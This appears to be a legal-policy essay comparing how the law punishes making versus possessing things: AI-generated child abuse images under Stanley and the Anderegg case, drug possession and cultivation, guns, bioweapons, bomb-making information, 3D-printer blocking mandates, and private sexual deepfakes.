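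*7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, nonetheless called Supreme Court review likely. Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, want the Justices to reconsider the law. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-made CSAM on today's scale and that its reasoning at least deserves reconsideration. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age*, goes further and calls for changing the obscenity exception.

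The Court could extend the *Osborne* exception to obscene images of imaginary children while leaving most of *Stanley* intact. Anderegg would then lose his protection for possession, and the mismatch between the two charges would disappear. Or the Court could resolve the mismatch by protecting the making of such images too.

### Two charges from one laptop

As things stand, a jury could convict Anderegg of making images that he had a constitutional right to keep. For a first offence, Congress set a minimum of five years in prison for producing such images and no minimum for simple possession.

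One reason to think the right to keep obscene images at home includes a right to generate them is that a person has to get an image somehow. He can buy it, accept it from a friend, bring it home from abroad or make it. The Supreme Court has already allowed the government to cut off the first three. If the government can also punish him for making it, he has a right to keep obscene images but no lawful way to acquire any. A right that covered only keeping images would also favour collectors, because a man who generates a picture and deletes it a minute later has barely possessed anything, yet he has produced as much as a man who keeps his pictures for years.

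Freedom of thought is another reason. Stanley's films were other people's work, and all he did was watch them. A prompt describes something the user is imagining, and if he generates the picture alone, he is its only audience. Punishing him for that comes closer to punishing a fantasy than punishing Stanley would have done. (How close depends on how much of the picture is really his, since the model supplies most of the detail.)

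The Seventh Circuit opinion offers Anderegg's lawyers some help. While rejecting the commerce argument, Lee wrote that once the "production materials" had entered the home, the owner's First Amendment right prevailed over the government's power to regulate. If those materials include the laptop and the model, the right seems to protect using them as well. But Lee probably didn't mean anything that broad. He had just listed production, along with distribution and transfer, as conduct that the government had charged separately, and he described the question before the court as a narrow one about possession.

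The first argument against protection is that the Supreme Court has called the right in *Stanley* narrow, and a lower court could refuse to extend it to making images without contradicting any Supreme Court decision. In *Stanley* itself, Marshall's remark about chemistry books suggests he assumed that a state could ban distilling spirits at home, which hints that it could ban generating images there too. But this comparison holds only if a generated image is more like a bottle of spirits than like a book, which is the point in dispute.

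A more practical objection is that making images, unlike keeping them, adds to the number in existence. Stanley had three reels of film, while Anderegg allegedly had more than 13,000 images. He could have sent any of them to a stranger in seconds, and prosecutors say he did send some. A ban on generation would prevent such leaks by stopping the images from being made. But Marshall rejected much the same argument when Georgia made it for its ban on possession. In both cases the harm comes only if the image gets out, so if that risk cannot justify punishing a man for keeping an image, it is hard to see why it should justify punishing him for making one.

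Lee's point about training data is more persuasive because it applies specifically to generation. A user who gets his pictures from a model trained on recorded abuse benefits from that abuse, somewhat as Osborne did. But the model is already trained when he downloads it, and running it requires no new photographs of anyone. The argument is stronger against people who collect abuse images to train a model or an add-on, and the law can already punish them for possessing those images.

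Under the reasoning of *Stanley*, generating a wholly fictional image in private deserves about as much protection as keeping it. But the Supreme Court's record since 1971 would make that a risky ruling for a lower court. If a jury convicts Anderegg on Count 1, he can raise the question on appeal to the Seventh Circuit.

Even if he wins, the ruling might not help people who use hosted services, because prosecutors can argue that these users received their images from a company. Two people could type the same prompt, one into a website and the other into a program on a laptop, and only the second would have an argument under *Stanley*.

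*Anderegg* is also of little help with Tom and Anna, because the ruling depends on the concession that the pictures showed nobody real. The Supreme Court remarked in 2002 that altered photographs of real children are closer to the images in *Ferber*, and a court could say something similar about sexual deepfakes of real adults.

### Canada and England

The Supreme Court of Canada removed the same mismatch in *R v Sharpe* (2001). Canada's ban on possessing child pornography covered drawings and some written works, including ones about imaginary children. The court upheld the ban but created two exceptions. One protects written or visual material that a person creates alone and keeps solely for personal use. The other protects certain private recordings of lawful sexual activity that the person made or appears in. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, who wrote the main opinion, also applied both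 exceptions to the offence of making child pornography. Otherwise, she reasoned, people could lawfully keep such material but still be prosecuted for creating it.

McLachlin was thinking of private journals and drawings. Whether an AI user creates an image "alone" is open to argument. Local generation qualifies if the word means only that no one else took part in making that particular picture. If it means that the picture must be the user's own expression, typing a single line gives the user a weaker claim than drawing would, though hours of careful prompting would strengthen it. The comparison with a journal is also weaker when the image looks like a photograph. Nobody will mistake a sketch for evidence that someone abused a child, but a police officer who finds a realistic AI image may have to start looking for a victim.

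England has no equivalent of *Stanley* or *Sharpe*. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it a crime to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, real or imaginary, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must either focus on the child's genital or anal area or show a sexual act listed in the section.

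That offence covers drawings, cartoons and other images that do not look like photographs. Older laws already punish both making and possessing images that look like photographs, so they would probably cover Anderegg's realistic pictures. The Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 applies a related rule to some violent and otherwise extreme pornography, including of adults. It applies even if the people in the image do not exist, as long as a reasonable viewer would think they were real.

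The 2009 Act offers some defences, such as having a legitimate reason for possessing the image, or having received it unasked and not kept it for an unreasonable time. It is not a defence that the person made the image himself and showed it to nobody, so a man who draws such a picture and keeps it locked away at home has committed an offence. An English prosecutor therefore does not need to separate making from keeping.

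## What have drug laws shown about punishing possession and punishing supply?

Drug law has long treated possession, production and supply as separate crimes. Courts in Alaska and South Africa have held that adults may use cannabis in private, even though selling it remained a crime, while the US Supreme Court has allowed Congress to ban growing cannabis for personal use. Oregon decriminalised possession of small amounts of any drug in 2021 and made it a crime again in 2024, which gave researchers a rare chance to study the effects of a possession offence. Some of these lessons apply to AI better than others, mainly because a file, unlike a drug, isn't used up.

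### Quantity as evidence of intent

A 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking distinguishes possessing, buying or growing drugs for personal consumption from trafficking, which it calls "serious". The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Minister of Justice and Constitutional Development and Others v Prince* (2018) describes the same distinction in South African law, which had one section on use and possession and another on dealing. Possession with intent to supply falls between the two, and many countries punish it much like dealing even though nobody has received any drugs yet.

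Growing cannabis for one's own use is harder to classify as possession or supply. South Africa's definition of dealing included cultivation, so growing a single plant for oneself was legally dealing, while keeping the same amount in a jar was only possession. Anderegg is in a similar position, since the law treats making an image for himself as far more serious than keeping it.

Prosecutors can rarely prove directly what someone meant to do with a drug, so they point to how much the person had. A South African statute once presumed that anyone with more than 115 grams of cannabis was dealing, until the Constitutional Court struck this down in 1995. In *Prince*, the judges still treated a large quantity as a sign that some of it was for other people, but the prosecution had to prove that beyond reasonable doubt. They said a police officer who could not tell whether the cannabis was for personal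 use should not make an arrest. They admitted that this left the line uncertain, but said officers already make similar judgements about negligent driving. Germany's 2024 cannabis law instead sets fixed limits, allowing an adult to carry up to 25 grams in public, keep up to 50 grams at home and grow three plants.

A count of AI-made files would not serve the same purpose well. A large quantity of drugs suggests an intent to supply because one person can smoke only so much, and because most users would not spend the money for a large stock on themselves. Neither reason applies to files. The 13,000 images that Anderegg allegedly had on his laptop show that he ran the program many times, but they are weak evidence of whether he meant to send any. Tom needs only one picture of Anna to reach everyone at their university, because he can send it repeatedly and still have it. A limit of 100 images,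 for example, would apply to somebody who left a program running overnight while leaving Tom's conduct uncovered.

A draft message, a price list or a copy in a shared folder would be better evidence of intent to share. The number of different people in the pictures might matter at sentencing, if making such a picture is itself a wrong to the person in it, but it doesn't show whether the maker planned to share anything.

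### Two courts that protected cannabis at home

*Stanley* left governments free to punish people for keeping narcotics at home. So after police in Alaska arrested a man named Ravin for possessing marijuana in 1972, he relied on the state constitution, which expressly protects privacy, as well as the federal one.

In *Ravin v. State*, the Supreme Court of Alaska (1975) denied that anyone has a fundamental right to marijuana. Few people, the judges thought, would feel that they had lost something of critical importance without it. But privacy in the home was a fundamental right, so the state had to show a "close and substantial" connection between the ban and public welfare. The experts' evidence suggested that marijuana, as Americans then used it, did far less damage than alcohol or tobacco. Some studies pointed to dangers from heavy use, but the judges held that "mere scientific doubts" were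 not enough. They accepted that the state had good reason to worry about teenagers and drivers, and still found that this did not justify intruding on adults at home. The right did not cover buying or selling, or keeping enough at home to suggest an intention to sell. (Nobody had recorded where police arrested Ravin, so the judges sent the case back to find out whether he qualified.)

The *Prince* judges unanimously reached a similar result 43 years later. They built on an earlier South African case about pornography, in which Justice Didcott had written that the erotic material he chose to keep at home for himself was "nobody's business but mine". The state's main witness, a pharmacist, swore that alcohol and tobacco were far less harmful than cannabis. The judges weighed this against a World Health Organisation report and a statement by South Africa's drug authority, which found few data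 showing that criminalising supply reduces cannabis abuse. The government had to justify the ban and failed to do so.

*Prince* goes further than the American cases. A lower court had protected cannabis only in private dwellings, so a man with some in his pocket would have committed a crime by stepping off his own property. The Constitutional Court extended the right to anything an adult does with cannabis "in private", at home or elsewhere. That boundary is more sensible for files, since people carry them on their phones.

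The Constitutional Court also protected growing cannabis for personal use. It refused to legalise buying because buyers need a dealer, which people who grow their own do not. South Africans therefore have a lawful way to obtain the cannabis they are allowed to keep, whereas the US Supreme Court never gave Stanley a lawful way to obtain his films. The closest equivalent for AI would be a right to generate images privately.

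But the drug in both cases mainly endangers the person who takes it. The Alaska judges wrote that something stops being wholly private once it affects the public, directly or indirectly. Under their test, a person who privately generates pictures of imaginary adults would have a strong claim, and a state that wanted to ban private images of imaginary children would need evidence that they lead to harm. Tom's claim is weaker because, unlike a man smoking alone in his kitchen, he has involved another real person, Anna, who never agreed to the picture.

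### Six plants and a national market

Diane Monson grew six cannabis plants in California to treat back pain and muscle spasms, on her doctor's recommendation. In August 2002, county deputies and federal drug agents came to her home. The county officials concluded that she was obeying state law, but after a three-hour standoff the federal agents destroyed her plants. She and another patient, Angel Raich, sued. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress could ban home-grown marijuana even where a state allowed it. The Court based its decision on Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states and did not treat the case as one about privacy.

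Justice John Paul Stevens based his main argument on a 1942 case about wheat. To keep prices up, the government had limited a farmer named Filburn to 11.1 acres of wheat, but he planted 23, intending to use the extra on his own farm. One farmer's wheat could not change the national price, but many farmers supplying themselves would buy less, and they would be tempted to sell whenever prices rose. The Court therefore considered the combined effect of all such farmers.

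Stevens reasoned that home-grown marijuana would affect its market in the same way, because it is interchangeable with what dealers sell, police have trouble telling the two apart, and strong demand would draw some of it into the illegal trade. He concluded that an exemption would leave a "gaping hole" in federal drug law. Congress needed only a rational basis for believing this, so he did not require proof that it was happening. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that if Congress could regulate this, it could regulate "virtually anything".

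Part of this argument counts against banning private generation. The government wanted farmers to keep buying wheat, so every farmer who supplied himself undermined its policy. But a government that wants to end an illegal trade should want customers to leave it. A person who makes his own images has less reason to pay anyone else for them. The Court made a similar point in 2002 when it predicted that producers would switch from real images to virtual ones.

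The risk of leakage carries over better, and in one respect it is worse for files. Tom can send a copy and still keep his own, while Monson would have had less cannabis for herself if she had sold some. Suppose a million people each keep one secret deepfake of a different person, and one in every hundred files eventually gets out (these figures are invented, and nobody knows the true rate). That would make 10,000 victims, even though almost any of the makers could truthfully say that his own file would probably never leave his phone. But there is no national demand for Anna's picture, as there is for cannabis. It would get out because Tom boasted, lost his temper or was careless. A legislature would need evidence of how often that happens and whether a ban would prevent it.

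A ban on privately generating AI images would probably need better evidence than Congress needed for marijuana in *Raich*. Justice Stevens noted in that case that courts do not require detailed findings from Congress unless there is a special concern such as free speech, and pictures usually are speech. In *Osborne*, the Supreme Court accepted a thinly supported market argument, but only for photographs of real abuse. In *Anderegg*, the Seventh Circuit held that Congress's commerce power does not override the right in *Stanley* to possess obscene material at home. *Raich* helps explain how Congress can regulate what happens on a laptop at home, but it does not decide whether a constitutional right protects the user.

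The aggregation argument is more convincing when applied to paying customers. Subscriptions to a nudification website together keep it running, even though no single one makes a difference to anyone. That is a reason to act against such sites, which a government can do without searching any customer's phone.

### What happened in Oregon

Oregon voters approved Measure 110 in November 2020. From February 2021, people carrying small amounts of drugs such as heroin or fentanyl were fined $100 instead of being arrested, according to Scientific American. Supplying drugs remained a crime. Overdose deaths then rose steeply, and in April 2024 the governor signed a law that made personal possession a misdemeanour with up to six months in jail (Brown University, 2024).

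Researchers disagree about whether Measure 110 caused any of those deaths. Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, used a synthetic control, which combines data from other states to estimate what would have happened in Oregon without the change. He concluded that decriminalisation caused 181 additional deaths in 2021, an increase of 23%. Joshi, Rivera and colleagues (2023) found no evidence of a link in Oregon or Washington, where the state's supreme court had struck down the possession law in February 2021.

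Fentanyl, a very potent opioid, complicates both results because it spread through Oregon's drug supply in the same months that the law changed. *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared states from 2008 to 2022. It too found more deaths than expected at first, but the increase disappeared after adjusting for fentanyl. The plausible range was then from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more over two years. The paper also found that deaths in Washington rose faster after the state made possession a crime again.

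Zoorob and colleagues measured fentanyl by its share of the drug samples that police sent to laboratories. Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, point out that if police stop arresting people for possession, they may send in fewer samples of other drugs, which would raise fentanyl's share even if the supply had not changed. When they used other measures of fentanyl, they still found an increase in deaths. Their main estimates, from a synthetic control with data up to 2023, are about 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon and 1,895 in Washington. City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, an opinion piece against decriminalisation, adds that the economists found no comparable rise in deaths in California, Nevada or Idaho. This matters because Zoorob and colleagues had found that fentanyl surged in those states at about the same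 time.

Reason's *Did decriminalizing drugs lead to more deaths in Washington and Oregon?* (2026) accused the City Journal writer of overstating the evidence. OPB (2025), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported that a three-year Portland State University project attributed the deaths to the pandemic and fentanyl. The 2026 estimates use more data than the earlier ones and answer the main objection to them, so they make it more likely that decriminalisation caused deaths, but they do not establish how.

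Oregon also got little of the treatment that voters had been promised. Zoorob and colleagues note that the state paid out most of the money more than 18 months after the law took effect. Portugal, by contrast, expanded treatment when it ended criminal penalties for personal possession in 2001. In British Columbia, a decriminalisation pilot cut police reports of possession by 39%, but overdose deaths fell no faster than in Ontario or Alberta, according to *B.C. Decriminalization Results* (2026).

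Private generation has no equivalent of an overdose, so these death counts can't predict whether a ban would protect people like Anna. But the dispute over fentanyl suggests how hard it could be to measure a ban's effects. If a state banned private generation just as a much better open-weight model came out, researchers would struggle to separate the two effects. Police seizures would also partly reflect how hard the police were looking.

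A possession offence may also reach few of the people who break it. In 2016, when possession was still a felony in Oregon, police arrested about 23,130 people for it, or 7% of the roughly 327,160 Oregonians with a drug addiction, according to OPB's *A Portland State University study upends assumptions about Measure 110 impacts* (2024). Drug users have to meet sellers and carry what they buy, and some use drugs in the street. Someone generating images at home does none of this, so police would probably catch an even smaller share.

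### Who gets caught

When police can catch only a few offenders, it matters a great deal whom they stop and search. In 2017, Oregon reduced possession of a "user quantity" from a felony to a misdemeanour for people without a criminal record. According to a presentation in the minutes of the Alaska Legislature (2025), arrests for possession fell by 18% and racial disparities in felony cases fell substantially. But the presentation described the disparities as "merely transferred", so the lower penalty had made the inequality less damaging without removing it.

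Before Oregon made possession a crime again, the Oregon Criminal Justice Commission's *Racial & Ethnic Impact Statement* (2024) predicted that Black people would once more be over-represented among those convicted, but by only a fifth as much as in 2015 and 2016.

A possession offence also affects when police may search a home. Before Alaska's courts protected home use, the smell of growing marijuana was good evidence of a crime inside. A legal bulletin from the Alaska Department of Public Safety describes a later ruling that the smell was no longer good evidence, because it does not show how much marijuana is there. The officer in that case had also reported high electricity use but did not say how high.

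An image model on a laptop is like that smell, because it has many lawful uses and does not show what the owner has made with it. If private generation were legal and only sharing were a crime, police would need some sign of sharing before they searched. If generation were also a crime, they would have a reason to look for weaker clues, and the burden would probably fall most on people whose devices they already search most often. Drug arrests cannot show which groups those would be, because much drug policing happens on the street.

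### Why supply is different for files

Punishing suppliers has a mixed record too. Brookings (2024) describes police agencies that pursue fentanyl suppliers, hoping to raise prices and so reduce use in the long run. It suggests that badly affected areas consider shifting some of that effort to open-air drug markets, treatment programmes and overdose response. In *Raich*, Stevens observed that the drug trade had thrived despite vigorous enforcement.

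Even so, arresting a drug supplier affects his existing customers, because they have to keep buying. They must find someone else, perhaps at a higher price or greater risk. Tom needs the supplier of his model only once, and he can give copies to friends without running short himself. Closing the site he got it from would mostly affect people who had not downloaded the model yet. Nudification websites are closer to drug dealers in this respect, because their users need them every time.

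## How do weapons laws treat what people make and keep at home?

Most gun owners never shoot anybody, so a ban on keeping guns punishes some people who would have done no harm. Whether the law bans possession anyway depends on the weapon. In the United States, most adults may keep a handgun at home, and in many states they may make one there, but a person who keeps a nerve agent at home for use as a weapon commits a serious crime even if he never uses it. Laws on weapons information also differ between countries. American federal law punishes people who teach bomb-making for a criminal purpose, while British law can punish someone for reading about it. In 2026, New York and California passed laws aimed at machines that can be used to make guns.

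### Guns at home and in public

Washington, D.C. once banned almost all handguns, even at home. Dick Heller, a special police officer who carried a handgun at work, wanted to keep one in his house. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to keep a gun for self-defence, and that the need for self-defence is greatest in the home. He wrote that the right does not cover "dangerous and unusual" weapons, and he did not overturn older rules such as the ban on possession by felons.

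Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, reviewed studies of handgun deaths and thought the city could reasonably conclude that its ban would save lives. Scalia replied that putting a right in the Constitution "takes certain policy choices off the table".

*Heller* and *Stanley* both protect people at home, but for different reasons. Stanley's right depended on his films staying private, so it did not extend beyond his home. The right in *Heller* is based on self-defence, which people may also need elsewhere. In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Court therefore extended it to carrying a handgun in public and struck down a New York rule that gave licences only to people who could show a special need. The Court also told judges to ask whether a gun law resembles the country's historical gun laws, without weighing its benefits against its burdens. As a result, evidence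 that a ban would save lives counts for less in an American gun case than similar evidence did in the Alaskan and South African cannabis cases.

The Court is now considering which guns the right covers. On 30 June 2026, it agreed to hear challenges to a ban on AR-15 rifles in Cook County, Illinois (*Viramontes*), and a similar ban in Connecticut (*Grant*), according to Halbrook (2026) in *Seventh Circuit Decides Barnett*. Viramontes has since withdrawn, and the first case is now *Khaya v. Cook County*. News From The States' *US Supreme Court to weigh bans on AR-15s, similar guns* (2026) traces the Cook County ban to a 1989 shooting at a California school, in which a man with a semiautomatic rifle killed five children. Both bans forbid possession by every owner because of what a very few have done. The law professor Joseph Blocher told Gooding (2026), in *Supreme Court to decide whether AR-15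 bans violate Second Amendment*, that earlier cases were mainly about who may have guns and where they may carry them, while this one is about which kinds of weapon the amendment protects.

The Justices heard arguments on 2 December 2026 and have not yet ruled. CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) described a closely divided Court, while ABC News' *Supreme Court appears likely to strike bans on AR-15 assault-style guns* (2026) predicted that the challengers would win. About a dozen states have laws that the ruling could affect.

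### Homemade guns and kits

Federal law regulates commercial gunmakers much more closely than hobbyists. Anyone who may lawfully own a gun can make an ordinary one for personal use without a licence, a serial number or a background check. This exemption excludes machine guns and some other weapons, and several states have stricter rules.

For a long time this exception mattered little because making a gun took skill and equipment. Then companies began selling kits of nearly finished parts. They did not call the kits firearms, so they sold them without serial numbers or background checks, and buyers could assemble "ghost guns" that police found very hard to trace. Police told federal authorities about nearly 27,500 privately made guns recovered from crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 six years earlier (Lieb, 2026, *'It's not going to work'*).

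In 2022 the federal firearms agency ruled that some of these kits already counted as firearms. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that people call something they bought at IKEA a table before they have put it together. Because the challengers had attacked the whole rule, the Court did not decide how unfinished a kit must be to fall outside it.

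*VanDerStok* allows the government to regulate the seller, who must have a licence, put a serial number on the part and run a background check on the customer. It does not stop anyone from building a gun for himself. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule that regulated the companies that supply nudification tools but not Tom's use of his laptop.

Some evidence suggests that controls on supply have worked. According to the California governor's figures, reported in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026), police recovered 17% fewer ghost guns from crimes in 2025 than in 2024, and 37% fewer than in 2021. But California changed several gun laws in those years, and its gun homicides also fell by 19% in 2025, so controls on kits may not explain all of the decline. These controls also may not stop people who can make guns with a 3D printer instead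 of a kit.

### Weapons that nobody may keep

Countries that join the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins for use as weapons. Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 make the same promise about poisons. Both treaties require governments to impose these bans on their own citizens. The bans cover a weapon kept at home, even if its owner made it himself and never showed it to anyone.

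Under American law, a person who possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. Since 2001 it has also been a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. For this lesser offence, prosecutors do not have to prove that the owner planned an attack. Quantity is better evidence of purpose here than it would be for AI-made images, because research requires only a limited amount of a dangerous agent.

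The law acts before anyone uses a biological weapon because one release can kill thousands of people, and no one can call back a contagious disease. If police waited until someone used the weapon, they would be too late to prevent the harm. A total ban also places little burden on law-abiding people, since researchers may keep agents for peaceful work and no one needs a biological weapon to defend a home.

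The size of the harm can justify punishing many owners who would never have used the weapon. Suppose, with invented figures, that one owner in 100,000 would use a weapon that kills 10,000 people, and one owner in ten would use a weapon that kills one person. Both weapons would cause an average of one death for every ten owners. A legislature that would ban the second weapon has the same reason to ban the first, although almost every owner of the first is harmless.

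In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered how far such a ban reaches into ordinary life. Bond, a microbiologist, had repeatedly put irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that carries out the chemical weapons treaty, whose wording seemed to cover what she had done. The Court threw out the conviction because it did not believe Congress had meant to "reach into the kitchen cupboard" over an assault that a state could handle. It read a very broad possession law in light of the kind of catastrophe that had justified it.

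The severity of a harm can justify an early rule, but it doesn't make the rule easier to enforce. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the 1972 treaty, which has no inspectors.

### Bomb-making instructions

Instructions are harder to regulate than weapons because many people have good reasons to read them, and because they do nothing until somebody follows them.

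Section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code, enacted in 1999, makes it a federal crime to teach people how to make or use explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute such information, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to share the information with a particular person while knowing that he plans to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A chemistry lecturer who has neither that intent nor that knowledge doesn't violate the section. Neither does a man who writes a bomb manual and leaves it in his desk, because the section applies only when he passes the information on, though he may break other laws if he starts to plan an attack.

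Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. In 2019 Parliament added viewing such information online and raised the maximum sentence to 15 years. The government had first proposed to punish only people who viewed it three or more times, but dropped that condition. The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant had a terrorist purpose. Someone who asked an AI model for such information and saved the answer would probably be making a record under section 58, even if nobody else ever read it.

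Section 58 protects innocent readers mainly through a defence of "reasonable excuse", which expressly includes journalism, academic research and having no reason to know what a document contained. Once a defendant produces evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. But a harmless excuse is not always a reasonable one. In *R v G* (2009), a mentally ill prisoner said that he had collected terrorist material to annoy the prison staff. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this was no defence.

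Under the British law, police can catch a person who is preparing an attack alone and has told nobody. Section 842(p), the American law, would not cover that person. But under the British law, some curious people have to explain their reading to the police, and police have a reason to look at what people read. The American law avoids most of that intrusion because it depends on communication, which at least one other person can report.

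American law goes further for nuclear weapons, restricting even information about their design. The government has argued that the Atomic Energy Act covers this information from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen working from public sources. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case a few months later after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on the argument.

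### Files for printed guns

A file for a 3D-printed gun is information, but a printer can turn it into an object with little human work. In 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed put the files for a plastic pistol online. The State Department told the group to take them down under its rules on exporting weapons, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. Defense Distributed sued, arguing that the files were speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let the group repost them while the case continued, and two years later the government settled. A group of states then persuaded a judge in Seattle to block the settlement, but by then the files had been circulating for five years.

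*VanDerStok* was about kits of physical parts, so it did not settle whether a file for printing a gun is protected speech or closer to a gun part. Neither description is complete, because the file can teach an engineer how a weapon works, but someone can also print from it without understanding any of it.

State laws on gun files mainly target sharing. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute them to people who are not licensed manufacturers, and Defense Distributed challenged that law too. California allows lawsuits against people who knowingly distribute them. New York created two offences in 2026, distributing gun files and possessing them with intent to share. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes the law, reports that legislators reduced both from felonies to misdemeanours. They also added an exception for a sender who reasonably believes that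 the recipient won't print anything illegal. The exception does not clearly cover the possession offence, so a researcher who could legally send a file might still commit a crime by storing it.

A Washington State law signed on 24 March 2026 may go further. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2026), objected that it bans private individuals from even possessing the files. But *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*, from the trade site Fabbaloo, describes it as a law about intent that will not notably affect normal printing. If Fabbaloo is right, the law is closer to New York's approach than to section 58.

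### Machines that refuse

Many colour copiers will not copy a banknote. Since the 1990s, central banks have printed many notes with a pattern of small rings that copier software can detect. A group of central banks later developed a similar check for image-editing programs, and Adobe and other companies added it voluntarily. The check runs on the user's machine, so it can stop a copy without reporting the attempt to anyone.

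Central banks have published little about how well this works. It does not affect people who use older or unprotected software, and counterfeiters have kept making notes with ordinary office printers. It probably works best against people who would copy a note on impulse. Banknotes are also unusually easy to protect, because a central bank issues only a few designs and can put a machine-readable mark on each, and because hardly anyone has an honest need for an exact copy.

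Gun parts have none of these advantages, but New York and California are trying something similar. According to a California Legislature analysis, making a gun on a 3D printer without a licence was already illegal in the state, but there were "no true barriers" to doing it. The New York law, signed in May 2026, bans selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state unless it has technology that checks each design and blocks the printing of guns and illegal gun parts. Licensed gunsmiths are exempt if they get the attorney general's permission.

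The mandate has not started. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), a group of experts has a year to recommend standards, officials then have nine months to write rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that, in 2029 at the earliest. If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to write rules until they change their minds. The law also lets the state build a library of gun files for companies to test their software on. The state would then have to guard a collection of the files it is trying to keep from spreading.

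California's legislators weakened AB 2047 before the governor signed it on 26 September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) describes earlier versions that would have banned sales of 3D printers without technology to block gun printing from December 2029, and made it a crime to disable that technology in order to make guns. The final text (GovBuddy, *AB 2047*, 2026) drops that crime and has no fixed starting date. The state must wait for ASTM International, a private standards organisation, to publish a standard showing that blocking is feasible. If none exists by July 2029, the state may stop checking for one. A Washington State bill that would have required blocking from July 2027 died in committee.

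In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) predicts that ASTM will never publish such a standard, because many weapon parts have the same shapes as harmless objects. He argues that if software allowed a model of a hand drill, designers would make their guns look like drills. He is probably too pessimistic about the easiest cases. An employee of Physna, which sells shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology is ready, and software that compares designs with a library should at least catch exact copies of known files. Altered designs are harder to catch, and a filter that catches more of them is likely to block more pipes and wall hangers by mistake. Even the head of the Association of 3D Printing, which supports both bills, said it was "not going to work" because criminals would alter their designs or print elsewhere.

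Nobody can test these predictions against real crime until printers with blocking are on sale. People will also keep the printers they already own, more than three million worldwide.

Privacy depends on where the check takes place. If the printer compares each design with a list stored inside it, nobody else learns what the owner is making. If it sends the design to a company's server, that company can see every print job, just as the provider of a hosted AI service can see every prompt. Some manufacturers must keep their printers offline to protect sensitive designs, so they could not use the second method.

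### Does the severity of the harm explain these rules?

Much of weapons law intervenes earlier when a single use of a weapon could do worse and less reversible harm. Governments may forbid anyone to keep a biological weapon, but in the United States they usually have to let an adult keep a handgun. The same reasoning would justify early controls on AI help with making biological weapons.

But severity doesn't explain why two countries treat the same weapon differently. Handguns are as deadly in Britain as in the United States, yet Parliament banned almost all private handguns in Great Britain in 1997, after a man shot dead 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane. British law gives very little weight to a gun's value for self-defence, which the US Constitution does take into account. So the rule has to account for what honest people would lose under a ban, as well as the harm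 criminals could do without it.

That loss also helps to explain section 842(p), which fits the rule badly. It treats instructions for a pipe bomb and for a weapon of mass destruction alike, and applies only once somebody shares them. American law protects speech so strongly that even a possible catastrophe has rarely led to restrictions at an earlier stage. With counterfeiting, by contrast, one fake £10 note does very little damage, but Britain makes it an offence to reproduce a banknote without permission, even for private use. The ban deprives people of almost nothing, and the harm would build up if everyone made fake notes.

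Printed guns do not fit either, because they are no deadlier than guns from a shop. New York and California targeted the printer because the usual later controls, background checks and serial numbers, depend on a seller, and there is no seller when someone prints a gun at home. Similarly, there is no company in between when people generate AI images on their own computers.

These considerations conflict in the case of Tom's picture of Anna. The picture cannot kill anyone, and it does not expose her to other people until it leaves his phone, so the severity rule is a reason for the law to wait until he shares it. But once he does, he may never be able to take it back, and a ban on making such pictures would burden honest people far less than a ban on handguns. An early rule is therefore easier to defend than the size of the harm alone would suggest, provided that police could enforce it without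 searching everyone's phone.

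## Should making a sexual deepfake be a crime if it is never shared?

In England and Wales, Tom would commit a crime as soon as he made the picture of Anna. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence there to create a realistic intimate image of an adult without that person's consent, even if the creator never shows it to anyone. Less than four years earlier, the official adviser on law reform had recommended against such an offence. Most other places that punish sexual deepfakes still do so only if somebody shares the image.

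### Why the Law Commission rejected the offence

The Law Commission is an independent body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. In 2019 the Ministry of Justice asked it to review the rules on taking, making and sharing intimate images without consent. Parliament had written these rules piecemeal. They made it a crime to secretly photograph up a woman's skirt but not down her blouse, and the offence of sharing private sexual images excluded altered ones.

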